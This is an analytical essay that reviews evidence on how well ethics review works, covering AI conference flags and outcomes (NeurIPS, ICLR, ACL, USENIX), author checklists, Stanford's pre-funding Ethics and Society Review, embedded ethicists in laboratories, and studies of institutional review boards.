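Whether a paper reaches ethics review depends heavily on who happens to read it. Conference records show what happened to the papers that reached it. The most complete account covers NeurIPS 2021, whose chairs published a count at almost every step.

### One rejection in 9,122 submissions

| Stage at NeurIPS 2021 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 9,122 |
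| Flagged for ethics review | 265 |
| At least one ethics review | 250 |
| Two ethics reviews | 202 |
| Accepted on ethical conditions | 8 |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 1 |

Technical reviewers and area chairs flagged 2.9 percent of submissions. Bengio and colleagues recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to every flagged paper, even those with no chance of acceptance, because they wanted the process to educate authors. The conference rejected or imposed conditions on nine papers, 3.4 percent of those flagged.

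All eight conditionally accepted papers met their conditions. In the ninth case, the chairs decided that the authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. With a few more months, that paper might have been conditionally accepted too.

The conference accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29 percent, compared with 20 percent overall. About 42 flagged papers got in, 26 fewer than the overall rate would have predicted, and only one of those 26 was officially rejected on ethical grounds. Ethical concerns may have lowered other papers' scores, but the flagged papers may also have been weaker to begin with, since some reviewers flagged papers they simply disliked. To tell these explanations apart, the chairs would have to compare flagged and unflagged papers that had similar technical scores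 before any ethics reviewer commented.

Most ethics reviewers who found a problem asked the authors to discuss it in the paper. Some asked for extra experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could get the data or code. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31 percent. Many reviews raised no problem, and some authors had probably withdrawn their papers by the time the reviews appeared, so the low reply rate doesn't necessarily show indifference.

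### False flags and missed risks

Reviewers had wrongly flagged about a third of the NeurIPS 2021 papers that received two ethics reviews. The chairs caused some of these false flags by listing plagiarism on the review form as an example of an ethical issue, although the program chairs were supposed to handle plagiarism separately. Reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity.

The next year's chairs counted false flags more directly. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track. In 115 of the main-track cases, the reviewer had not specified the kind of problem. The chairs read all 115 papers and found an apparent issue in only 12. Of the 81 dataset papers, 50 had no apparent issue. At least 153 of the 500 flags (31 percent) were therefore false.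 The true share is probably higher, because the chairs gave no such count for the other 304 main-track papers.

Reviewers could not write down a reason for a flag that year, so ethics reviewers sometimes had to guess what the concern was. Requiring a reason does not solve the problem by itself. ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that handles most papers for the main language processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), requires a reason for each flag. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that in most cases reviewers left the text box empty or typed something like "None". A reviewer who types "No ethical concerns" under an ethics flag has probably misread the form.

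Other reviewers flagged papers for lacking an optional ethics section or for touching a sensitive subject. Alikhani and Prabhakaran told reviewers that using data, paying human annotators, or working on medicine, law or misinformation does not alone justify a full ethics review. They said a project that has annotators read hate speech may justify one, because the material could traumatise them, and that the reviewer should then explain the concern. Inadequate consent alone does not need a full ethics review, they said, because a technical reviewer who notices it can raise it with the authors directly.

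This would reduce the ethics reviewers' workload, but it would also return part of the ethical judgment to technical reviewers. If the reviewer of the invented face paper asked about consent and the authors replied that the photographs were public, the reviewer might accept that answer when a privacy lawyer might not. Telling reviewers to flag less will almost certainly reduce false flags and increase missed risks, and organizers who count only the false flags will think their guidance has worked.

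NeurIPS found evidence in both 2021 and 2022 that reviewers had missed risks. The 2021 keyword search found unflagged papers using withdrawn datasets, as well as work on surveillance. The chairs' examples of withdrawn datasets included Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and Tiny Images. In 2022 the chairs published a list of withdrawn datasets for reviewers to check, but they still had to search for terms such as "facial recognition" and again found papers with clear ethical issues that no technical reviewer had flagged.

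Neither team published the number of papers its search had found. That number would have given a catch rate for at least one kind of risk. If a search found 40 papers on face generation that ethics reviewers agreed had a real problem, and technical reviewers had already flagged 10 of them, the catch rate would be 25 percent. The organisers already have both lists, so someone would only need to read the papers that the search finds. The rate would apply only to subjects that a search can recognise, and it would probably overstate how often reviewers catch subtler problems.

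### NeurIPS since 2022

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Flag rate | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | Not published | 641 |

The 2021 and 2025 rows leave out the datasets track. Two teams of chairs reported different totals for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues reported 500 flagged papers in November 2022. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported 474 for the same conference, with 57 fewer in the main track and 31 more in the datasets track. Neither team explained the difference. The flag rate fell in 2023 whichever total is used.

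The 2023 chairs welcomed the fall in ethics flags, especially in the datasets track, where the rate dropped from 25 to 11 percent. They thought it meant that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate could also have fallen because reviewers paid less attention to ethics. The overall rate then rose to 5.5 percent in 2024, according to NeurIPS (2024). The chairs' interpretation would imply that researchers had become much less serious about ethics within a year. It seems more likely that the rate depends on the wording of the form, the guidance to reviewers and which research topics are popular, all of which can change quickly.

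The chairs also published a breakdown by type of concern, in which a paper can have more than one concern. They mistakenly divided the 2023 counts by 362, the number of flagged main-track papers in 2022, instead of 395. The corrected shares are all lower.

| Concern (main track) | 2022 | 2023 as published | 2023 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 13.0% | 33.7% | 30.9% |
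| Privacy and security | 17.4% | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 9.7% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications | 13.0% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 15.5% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 8.3% | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | New in 2023 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 4.7% | 10.8% | 9.9% |

The chairs wrote that reviewers had raised bias concerns at nearly triple the previous rate. The corrected figure is 2.4 times, but that is also misleading because the reviewers' options changed. In 2022 they could flag a paper without naming a concern, which happened with 80 papers, or answer "I don't know", which happened with 38. In 2023 they had to name a concern. If nobody who answered "I don't know" also named a concern, 244 papers had a named concern in 2022, and 47 of those (19 percent) involved bias.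 On that basis, the 2023 rate was about 1.6 times the 2022 rate.

In 2024 the number of flagged papers nearly doubled while the number of ethics reviewers fell slightly. Two reviews for each of the 958 flagged papers would have meant 1,916 reviews, or just over five for each of the 377 reviewers, and the guidelines asked for no more than five. NeurIPS did not say how many papers got two. It has published less about ethics review as the system has grown. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) announced 641 ethics reviewers but did not give the number of flagged papers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains at length how the chairs handled more than twice as many submissions as in 2020, but does not mention ethics review.

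### Screening the flags first

Other conferences have saved effort by having a few senior people check the flags before anyone writes an ethics review.

| Conference | Flagged | Examined in detail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 250 | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 | 5 conditional acceptances |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | Ethics committee recommended 4 rejections |

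In 2023, ICLR's five program chairs read all 190 flagged papers. They handled the plagiarism cases and those where they saw no immediate harm themselves, and passed the more difficult ones to an ethics committee. Doubts about the right to use data went to the senior chairs and the conference's legal team. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally, and either accepted the others after their authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical merit.

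ICLR also gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed the ethics of lower-scoring papers only if they came up for acceptance. This protects the conference's own programme with much less reviewing than the NeurIPS approach. But a weak paper with a serious ethical problem could be rejected on purely technical grounds, and its authors could then improve the experiments and submit it elsewhere without learning that anyone had worried about the ethics.

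At ACL in 2024, the ethics chairs decided that 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), about 20 papers dropped out because their authors withdrew them or the conference rejected them without review. The ethics committee reached 56 decisions. It found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four.

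Only one of the 56 papers that remained after screening was falsely flagged, so the screening clearly removed most false flags. It may also have removed some valid ones, because a single chair could dismiss a flag, and at NeurIPS two ethics reviewers disagreed about a quarter of the papers they both read. Some of the 316 papers that ACL's chairs set aside probably had a problem that a second reader would have wanted to discuss.

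ACL's record covers one more step than most because authors who use the shared service see their reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper to a particular conference. They committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues but only seven of the 26 with major ones (the chairs gave 27 in one place and 26 in another). ACL accepted 12 of the 19 with minor issues and three of the seven with major ones. It accepted those three after considering the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations, so a finding of major ethical issues did not rule out acceptance. ACL didn't report what happened to the other 19 papers with major issues. Their authors may have been revising them, received poor technical reviews too, or preferred another conference.

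### What the counts leave out about harm

Rejections and conditions are easy to count, but harm depends on what people later do with the data and models, and conferences don't track that. Tiny Images' creators withdrew the dataset, yet the NeurIPS chairs still found submissions that used withdrawn datasets. If withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop people from using it, one conference's rejection of a paper is unlikely to stop them either.

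The counts also combine conditions with very different effects. Restricting access to two million photographs could prevent someone from identifying a stranger. Adding a paragraph on privacy cannot do that directly, though it might influence a careful reader. Each would count as one conditional acceptance. The counts also don't reflect how widely a paper's products spread, even though missing one popular dataset could matter more than catching fifty papers whose code nobody runs.

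Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this. Under the NeurIPS (2026) rules for this year's conference, an ethics review becomes public only if the conference accepts the paper and the authors choose to release the review. The worst cases are the least likely to appear, so a study of public ethics reviews would make the process look gentler and the papers look better than they are.

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* is a shared table meant to help future chairs estimate their workload. It has columns for papers flagged, reviewed, conditionally accepted and rejected on ethical grounds, but none for risks discovered after publication. Adding one would take little work and would at least collect the complaints that now reach only a single year's chairs. It would still capture only the harms that somebody noticed and traced to a paper, and a conference with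 an easy complaints process would look worse than one with no process.

### Authors judging their own work

Conferences have also asked authors to assess the ethics of their own research. In 2020 NeurIPS required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The following year it made the statement optional, focused it on negative effects, and introduced a checklist. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) analysed 231 impact statements to see how much power authors thought they had to prevent harm and whom they held responsible for preventing it. These questions bear directly on delegation, because a thoughtful impact statement for the face paper could still leave consent to whichever company uses the model. But a statement records what authors were willing to write at the end of a project, which may differ from what they thought or did while running it.

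A checklist is easier to analyse because everyone answers the same questions. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 23 questions. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, 1,809 of them in the main track and the rest in Findings, a second tier.

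The finding most relevant to ethics, that 53 percent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, is best read as the share of papers that did not discuss risks. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", so a "no" does not necessarily mean that the authors thought there were none. Jinnath and Zhao examined the reasons for 223 "no" answers in the main track, about 12 percent of its papers. Many of the others in the 53 percent probably chose "not applicable", and some of them were right, since a paper on a faster way to parse sentences may have no risks worth discussing. It is unknown how many of the papers without a discussion of risks needed one.

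Authors who answered "no" to a checklist question were supposed to explain why. They left the explanation blank 17 percent of the time for the question about risks, the highest share for any question, and 3 percent of the time for a question about their use of AI assistants. Across all questions, about 45 percent of explanations for "no" were blank or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude test, though, because a short explanation such as "We use no personal data" may be complete.

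Some checklists contained contradictory answers. An author might say that the project used no human annotators or subjects and then, two lines later, that an ethics board had approved the work with them. Jinnath and Zhao's summary says that 6 percent of checklists had contradictions, but their detailed results show them in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5 percent) and in 18.1 percent of Findings papers. The detailed figures are probably right, since they are consistent with the published counts for each part of the form. In 77 main-track papers, the contradiction concerned human annotators or subjects. A reviewer who sees "no" at the top of that part of the form may skip the rest, including the question about ethics approval.

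Many of these contradictions are surely slips by tired people at a deadline, and software could prevent them by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". But an author who doesn't notice a contradiction is unlikely to have used the form to think. A "yes" is not much more reassuring, since Jinnath and Zhao found papers that answered "yes" to the question about risks but pointed to a section discussing only technical limitations. They also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because stronger papers report more, but authors who notice the pattern still have a reason to tick "yes".

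Language models can check some checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model, offered to NeurIPS authors, that compared their papers with the checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers. Such a tool could catch a "yes" that cites an irrelevant section. It would have more trouble spotting a risk that the paper never mentions, and the authors who most need checking may not volunteer.

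### When security conferences required an ethics section

The computer security conference USENIX Security went further in 2025. It required an ethics section in every submission, even papers on pure cryptography, and gave authors an extra page for it. This was a large change. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, searched papers at the four leading security conferences for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board". In 2024, these terms appeared in 28 percent of accepted papers at USENIX Security and 22 percent across the four conferences.

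The organisers enforced the rule strictly. Hantke and colleagues report that the organisers rejected over 20 percent of papers in the first of that year's two submission cycles, mainly because the ethics section was missing. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' totals for rejections under all submission policies: 245 papers in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385. If the 245 were more than 20 percent of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 papers and the second had more than 1,160, so the organisers rejected about 9 percent or less of the papers in the second cycle.

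Authors evidently learned the rule quickly. Whether they learned anything about ethics is unclear, because a paper could pass this check with a poor ethics section and fail it without raising any ethical problem. The check led to many rejections by the standards of ethics review. USENIX Security rejected a couple of hundred papers in one cycle without anyone needing to judge the research, whereas NeurIPS 2021 rejected one after its ethics reviewers had examined 250.

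Hantke's team also interviewed ten senior members of the field, most of whom had chaired a conference or its ethics committee, and ten junior researchers. More than half said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect. One said they thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and now use that thinking as a starting point for new papers. Supporters of the rule said that the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and who would therefore never write an ethics section if it were optional.

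Others feared that authors would merely comply with the rule. A former program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". A senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which led people to reuse passwords. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, which is roughly what the critics feared. The interviews don't reliably show how common this is, because they covered only 20 people, and volunteers for an interview about ethics probably care more about it than most. But it is easy to do, and reviewers would struggle to detect it. Hantke and colleagues still favour mandatory sections, with clearly defined exceptions. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* continues to require one.

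A few interviewees' comments illustrate how review might weaken people's sense of responsibility. One senior researcher argued that the field needed no further institutions and that ethics was no longer such a big concern, because IRBs, guidelines and conference ethics committees were already in place. This is one person's opinion, and the researcher also thought that colleagues had become more careful over the past 15 years. Several other interviewees warned that ethics committees see a paper only if a technical reviewer flags it, and one proposed that the committees also read a random sample.

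Three junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee while planning a study, when they could still change it. Two senior members recalled that the organisers had closed an earlier service for authors with ethical questions for lack of interest. One reason they gave was that the authors whose work most needs advice may not have thought about ethics enough to ask. Advice on request has the same weakness in hospitals, where some doctors avoid the ethics committee. To reach those authors early, a conference would have to contact them first, perhaps by asking a few questions when they register a project, and no major machine learning conference is known to do that.

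## Whether researchers change their work after review

Conference records end with the decision on a paper, but the project often continues. Authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, where the reviewer who raised an ethical concern no longer has any say. The authors' later actions are better evidence of whether the concern changed anything than their promises during review.

### Flagged papers and their next versions

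In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (September 2026), Kento Nishi and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT compared flagged papers with their later versions. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for ethics review between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn.

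Because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors between conferences, the team searched an open index of scholarly works for similar titles, the same surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search returned 6,618 candidates. The team read each of the 601 closest matches beside the original and judged that 446 were the same project.

For each pair, the team found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change to consent, oversight, data access or release as a change in *procedures*, and a change to the data, models, evaluations or experimental design as a change in *methods*. If the researchers had only rewritten their claims, limitations or discussion of harms, the team classed the change as mainly rhetorical.

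| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Methods or procedures changed in 76 of the 446 papers (17 percent). Some authors added safety evaluations, obtained consent or IRB review, or removed information that identified people. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they do not report how often two of them, working separately, would have chosen the same category.

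Seventeen percent is low partly because some of the other authors had nothing to fix. About a third of flags at NeurIPS were false. If the same was true here, roughly 300 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 would be about a quarter of those. New wording can also be what a reviewer wanted. At NeurIPS in 2021, most ethics reviewers who found a problem asked the authors only to discuss it.

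Many of these authors also probably never heard from an ethics reviewer. In 2023 ICLR reviewed the ethics of low-scoring papers only if they were being considered for acceptance, and the study covers only papers that were rejected or withdrawn. So it mostly measures how authors respond when a technical reviewer ticks a box and writes a comment, and advice from a specialist might have a larger effect.

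### Why authors kept their methods

Comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show why the authors changed it. Nishi's team therefore read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different situations. In 11 the research seemed to have changed, in eight it did not, and in six the practice already existed before the flag. Cases like those six can be miscoded. If a team had IRB approval all along but first mentions it in the second version, a reader comparing the two may mistake better reporting for a new procedure.

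In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Authors often answered that reviewer at length and conceded some points while the reviewers could still change their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from later versions, though the team does not say how many. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics had given the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5, so its authors had little reason to think the paper was rejected because of ethics.

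The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". The third accepted several concerns as "fair points", cut the part that reviewers had focused on, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This author still described the main criticism as "really about my presentation", though someone comparing the two versions would see much new data and might credit the reviewers with redirecting the research. The same author thought that computer science reviewers had too much power over which stories get published, a possible harm of review that the counts leave out.

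### The projects that disappeared

The main weakness of the 17 percent figure is that Nishi's team traced only 24 percent of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Researchers may have dropped some of the other 1,411 because of the flag, which is the strongest response possible. They may have abandoned others because the results were poor, or published versions that the search did not find. The estimated share of projects changed or dropped because of the flag depends on what one assumes about the untraced papers.

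| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced projects | Share of all 1,857 that responded |
|---|---|
| None changed | 4% |
| Authors dropped 5% of them because of the flag, and the rest did not change | 8% |
| They changed as often as the traced ones | 17% |
| Authors dropped 25% of them because of the flag, and the rest did not change | 23% |
| Authors dropped all of them because of the flag | 80% |

The top of this range is not believable. ICLR rejects most submissions, and many rejected papers never appear again for reasons unrelated to ethics. Time also explains part of the gap, because 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged submissions came from the 2026 conference. Their authors had less than a year after the decision to publish a new version before the study came out.

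The bottom of the range is probably too low, partly because the search favoured papers that had changed little. It ranked candidates by how closely their titles, authors and abstracts resembled the original, so it would be more likely to miss a paper whose team had thrown out its dataset and started again than one whose team had added a paragraph.

Running the same search on rejected papers that nobody had flagged would narrow the range considerably. Suppose it found 30 percent of them, compared with 24 percent of the flagged ones. If flags caused the whole difference, authors would have abandoned about 111 projects because of them, and the share that responded would be about 10 percent. If the search found 24 percent of both groups, few authors would have given up because of a flag.

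The study also needs unflagged papers as a comparison group. Researchers often add evaluations and clean their data after a rejection, and the study can't show how often they do so without an ethics flag. Suitable papers should be easy to find, because flagging is so inconsistent that ICLR must have many unflagged papers with the same problems as the flagged ones. If 17 percent of flagged papers that use personal data later changed their methods or procedures, and 12 percent of similar unflagged papers did, the flag would account for only 5 percentage points.

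The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. The conference has the most power over these authors because it can make acceptance conditional on changes. They may therefore have changed their work more than the rejected authors did. Nishi's team chose to follow the rejected papers to find out what authors do once the conference loses that power.

### Review before the money arrives

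At Stanford University, a faculty panel reviews AI projects before they start. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. After HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit, the panel reads the statements and sends comments, and the researchers reply in writing. The exchange takes one or two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and the researchers get no money until it ends.

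The panel considers the long-range effects that an IRB must ignore. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus, one of the founders, recalled a project on wearable robots. The researchers had dealt well with the risks to people testing the devices but had not considered the privacy of people who might wear them in daily life.

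*ESR* (2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The panel cleared about 60 percent after sending written comments and asked the other 40 percent for at least one more round. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) reports that in 80 percent of the projects that went another round, the panel raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. That is about 13 projects, or nearly a third of the total. At NeurIPS in 2021, technical reviewers flagged 3 percent of papers. The rates are not strictly comparable because the Stanford panel reads every proposal with ethics in mind, which is also the advantage of its approach.

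The panel eventually approved all 41 projects. The founders then surveyed the researchers. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent), and all were willing to go through it again. Judging by the confidence interval, about 26 researchers answered and 15 of them reported an influence.

Of the 35 smaller projects that the founders surveyed, 12 did not reply. If the review influenced 58 percent of the 23 that did, that is about 13 projects. Bounding the share among all 35 in the same way as for the ICLR papers gives 37 percent if the review influenced none of the 12 that did not reply, and 71 percent if it influenced all of them. This range is much narrower than the one for ICLR because two-thirds of the projects replied.

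It is harder to tell what the researchers meant by "influenced." Some may have dropped a dataset, and others may have thought a little more about privacy. They were also answering questions from the people who ran the review, which was linked to grants they might want again. Researchers who resented the review had less reason to reply. The founders acknowledge that respondents selected themselves and that there was no baseline for comparison.

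Stanford's 58 percent and ICLR's 17 percent don't show that early review works three times as well. At ICLR, 229 of the 446 traced papers (51 percent) changed in wording, methods or procedures. If their authors had been asked Stanford's survey question, many who changed only the wording might have answered yes, and the two figures would have been similar.

Much of the influence reported in the survey also seems not to have depended on a long exchange with the panel. Among researchers whom the panel asked for another round, 67 percent reported an influence. If they made up about 40 percent of respondents, as their projects did of all projects, then about half of the other respondents, who had only written a statement and received comments, must have reported one too. Writing the statement may have produced part of the influence by making researchers think for themselves.

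### What Stanford's researchers did differently

The engineer Sarah Billington led one of the first projects, on buildings that use sensors and machine learning to respond to the well-being of the people inside. The panel worried that an employer could use the system to monitor staff. Billington told Stanford HAI that her team had not thought this through. The team clarified its privacy safeguards, expanded its research into how people want others to use their data, and began considering new ways to anonymise it. She also said that the team had already been discussing privacy and that the panel had deepened the discussion. Her account of a review that improved the project is believable, although the team had not yet adopted the new anonymisation methods when she described them.

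A later project, on software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, went further. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that the researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. The panel then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Having a panel to consult led these researchers to take on more work themselves, the opposite of what critics of delegation fear. But the organisers picked the example, so it doesn't show how most teams behave.

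By the time of that letter, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Staff had coded each proposal and the panel's comments by type of risk. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. The letter argues that the review may have a lasting effect on how researchers work, but offers examples rather than new measurements. A good way to start measuring the effect would be to check whether teams kept the commitments coded over those five years.

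Stanford HAI does not seem to ask whether teams kept the promises in their ethics statements. *2026 Seed Grants*, this year's call for proposals, requires a final report with findings, impact, future plans and a list of publications, but does not mention those promises. The panel does have more influence at the start, because its recommendations are now among the criteria for choosing winners. But a team could still drop its safeguards after receiving the $75,000, much as ICLR authors dropped concessions after a rejection.

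The other difficulty is the number of proposals. Magnus said that reviewing 35 or 40 is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The European Union reviewed ethics on a larger scale in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme from 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist and had to write about an issue only if they declared one. Two or more outside experts then screened proposals that were in line for funding, and the most serious cases got a fuller assessment. For some grants, the funder's own staff first decided which proposals needed screening. This saves experts' time but has the same weakness as conference flagging.

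### Ethicists who join the team

Reviewers at Stanford and ICLR see a project once, or for a couple of weeks. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed a method that places a social scientist or philosopher in a laboratory for about three months. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), a report to the funder of the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, describes how ten doctoral students each visited two comparable laboratories, usually in different countries. The visitors regularly sat down with a researcher to discuss a decision the researcher was making. They asked what considerations mattered and what the alternatives were, and over the weeks both lists tended to grow.

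Many scientists at first denied that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here". After going through the exercise, a researcher in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" According to the argument about inductive risk, technical work contains value judgments that outsiders never see. The visitors' experience suggests that the researchers may not see them either, and that someone asking questions on the spot can help them notice.

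Some laboratories changed what they did. After a visitor asked about safety practices during a presentation, several people started wearing lab coats again. In another laboratory, a researcher dismissed a conversation about discarded nanomaterials as "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting them in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. One change was purely scientific. A researcher studying whether particles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates found nothing in the wet part of the cycle, and switched to the dry part after discussing the choice with the visitor.

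The visitors saw these changes themselves, which is better evidence than a survey answer. But they were also trying to bring the changes about, and their dissertations depended on the results. Each student compared two laboratories that both had a visitor, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one. Fisher and Guston describe changes in several laboratories but don't say how many of the 20 changed a practice, and they also count changes in awareness as results. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a recent study that applied the method, describes three stages in which a hidden assumption first shapes the work unnoticed, then the researcher notices it, and finally the researcher may deliberately change something. Only the last stage would count as a change in Nishi's table.

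A year and a half after a visit, one laboratory director recalled that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought the changes that lasted were those that fitted the student's own research motivations. This is a single recollection, but it is almost the only follow-up available for any of these methods. It also suggests that researchers are most likely to drop safeguards that require them to give something up.

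Medical AI has its own version, called embedded ethics. *Embedded ethics* proposed that ethicists take part throughout development, and *Embedded Ethics in Practice* explains that they attend team meetings and, where possible, work in the same building. In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, developers in focus groups suggested adding bioethicists to their teams, so there is some demand. There is little evidence of its effect, and most of it comes from the ethicists themselves. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, the ethicists on one project admitted that their own knowledge and preferences had affected which problems they found. They checked their list with the project's researchers and recommended that future projects also ask an outside ethicist. The outside check seems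 more useful, since colleagues on the same project could easily have missed the same problems.

Working this closely also puts an ethicist's independence at risk. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein point out in *From Affect to Action* that others tend to treat such people as either hostile outsiders or insiders who have been won over. A visiting ethicist is in the laboratory by invitation, and criticism that the director finds unbearable could end the visit. An anonymous conference reviewer who will never meet the researchers can be blunter.

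### Timing and leverage

| | Flag at ICLR | Stanford's review | Ethicist in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice comes | After the experiments | Before the grant | During the work |
| What researchers could lose | Acceptance, until the decision | The grant, until its release | Nothing formal |
| Reported effect | 17% of traced papers changed methods or procedures | 58% of respondents reported an influence on design | Changes in several of 20 laboratories |
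| Who judged the effect | Researchers comparing two versions | The researchers under review | The visitor |

Studies of earlier advice reported better results but measured them less rigorously. No study has applied one standard to all three approaches, so the table does not show which works best. The case for early advice rests more on ordinary reasoning than on these results. In the invented face project, a conference reviewer who objects to the missing consent is asking the team to throw away two million photographs and a trained model. A panel that objects before the grant is asking for a different plan. Someone in the laboratory could ask about consent in the week that a student writes the program to copy the photographs, when changing course would take a few days.

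Ethics advice planned for early in a project can still arrive too late. The funder of eMERGE, a US genomics research network, reserved the first year of one phase for ethical and social studies that would guide how the main study recruited people and reported their results. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports that the teams were under pressure to start recruiting, so most procedures were in place by the time the ethics results arrived. Early review works only if the project waits for it, and Stanford ensures this by holding back the money.

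Stanford's leverage is also limited, because it ends when the university releases the grant and doesn't reach teams with company funding. Nishi's team recommends that conferences require an early ethics plan before authors may submit a full paper. That would give conferences something like Stanford's timing, along with control over a publication venue that authors cannot easily replace. But NeurIPS, which received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, would have to read a plan for each one, plus plans for papers that are never written. If two people read each plan, as at Stanford, NeurIPS would need over 43,000 readings a year, or about 67 for each of the 641 ethics reviewers it recruited in 2025.

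## Studies and audits of institutional review boards

IRBs routinely read every research plan before work starts, a task that would overwhelm a conference the size of NeurIPS. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs and has used them for half a century, which should have been long enough to find out whether they protect people. But here too, researchers have mostly measured process.

### What researchers have measured

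In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady searched for empirical studies of US boards and found 43. Most dealt with the boards' structure, procedures or variation in decisions, and few with the welfare of participants. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) cites that review and three others in discussing the lack of a validated measure of how well boards protect participants. One of those three, described in Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, analysed ten tools for rating boards.

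*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 percent of reviews. They paid less attention to the rest of the Common Rule. In half of the reviews, they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although approval depends on that comparison. In 21 percent of reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, they did not discuss ways to reduce the risk.

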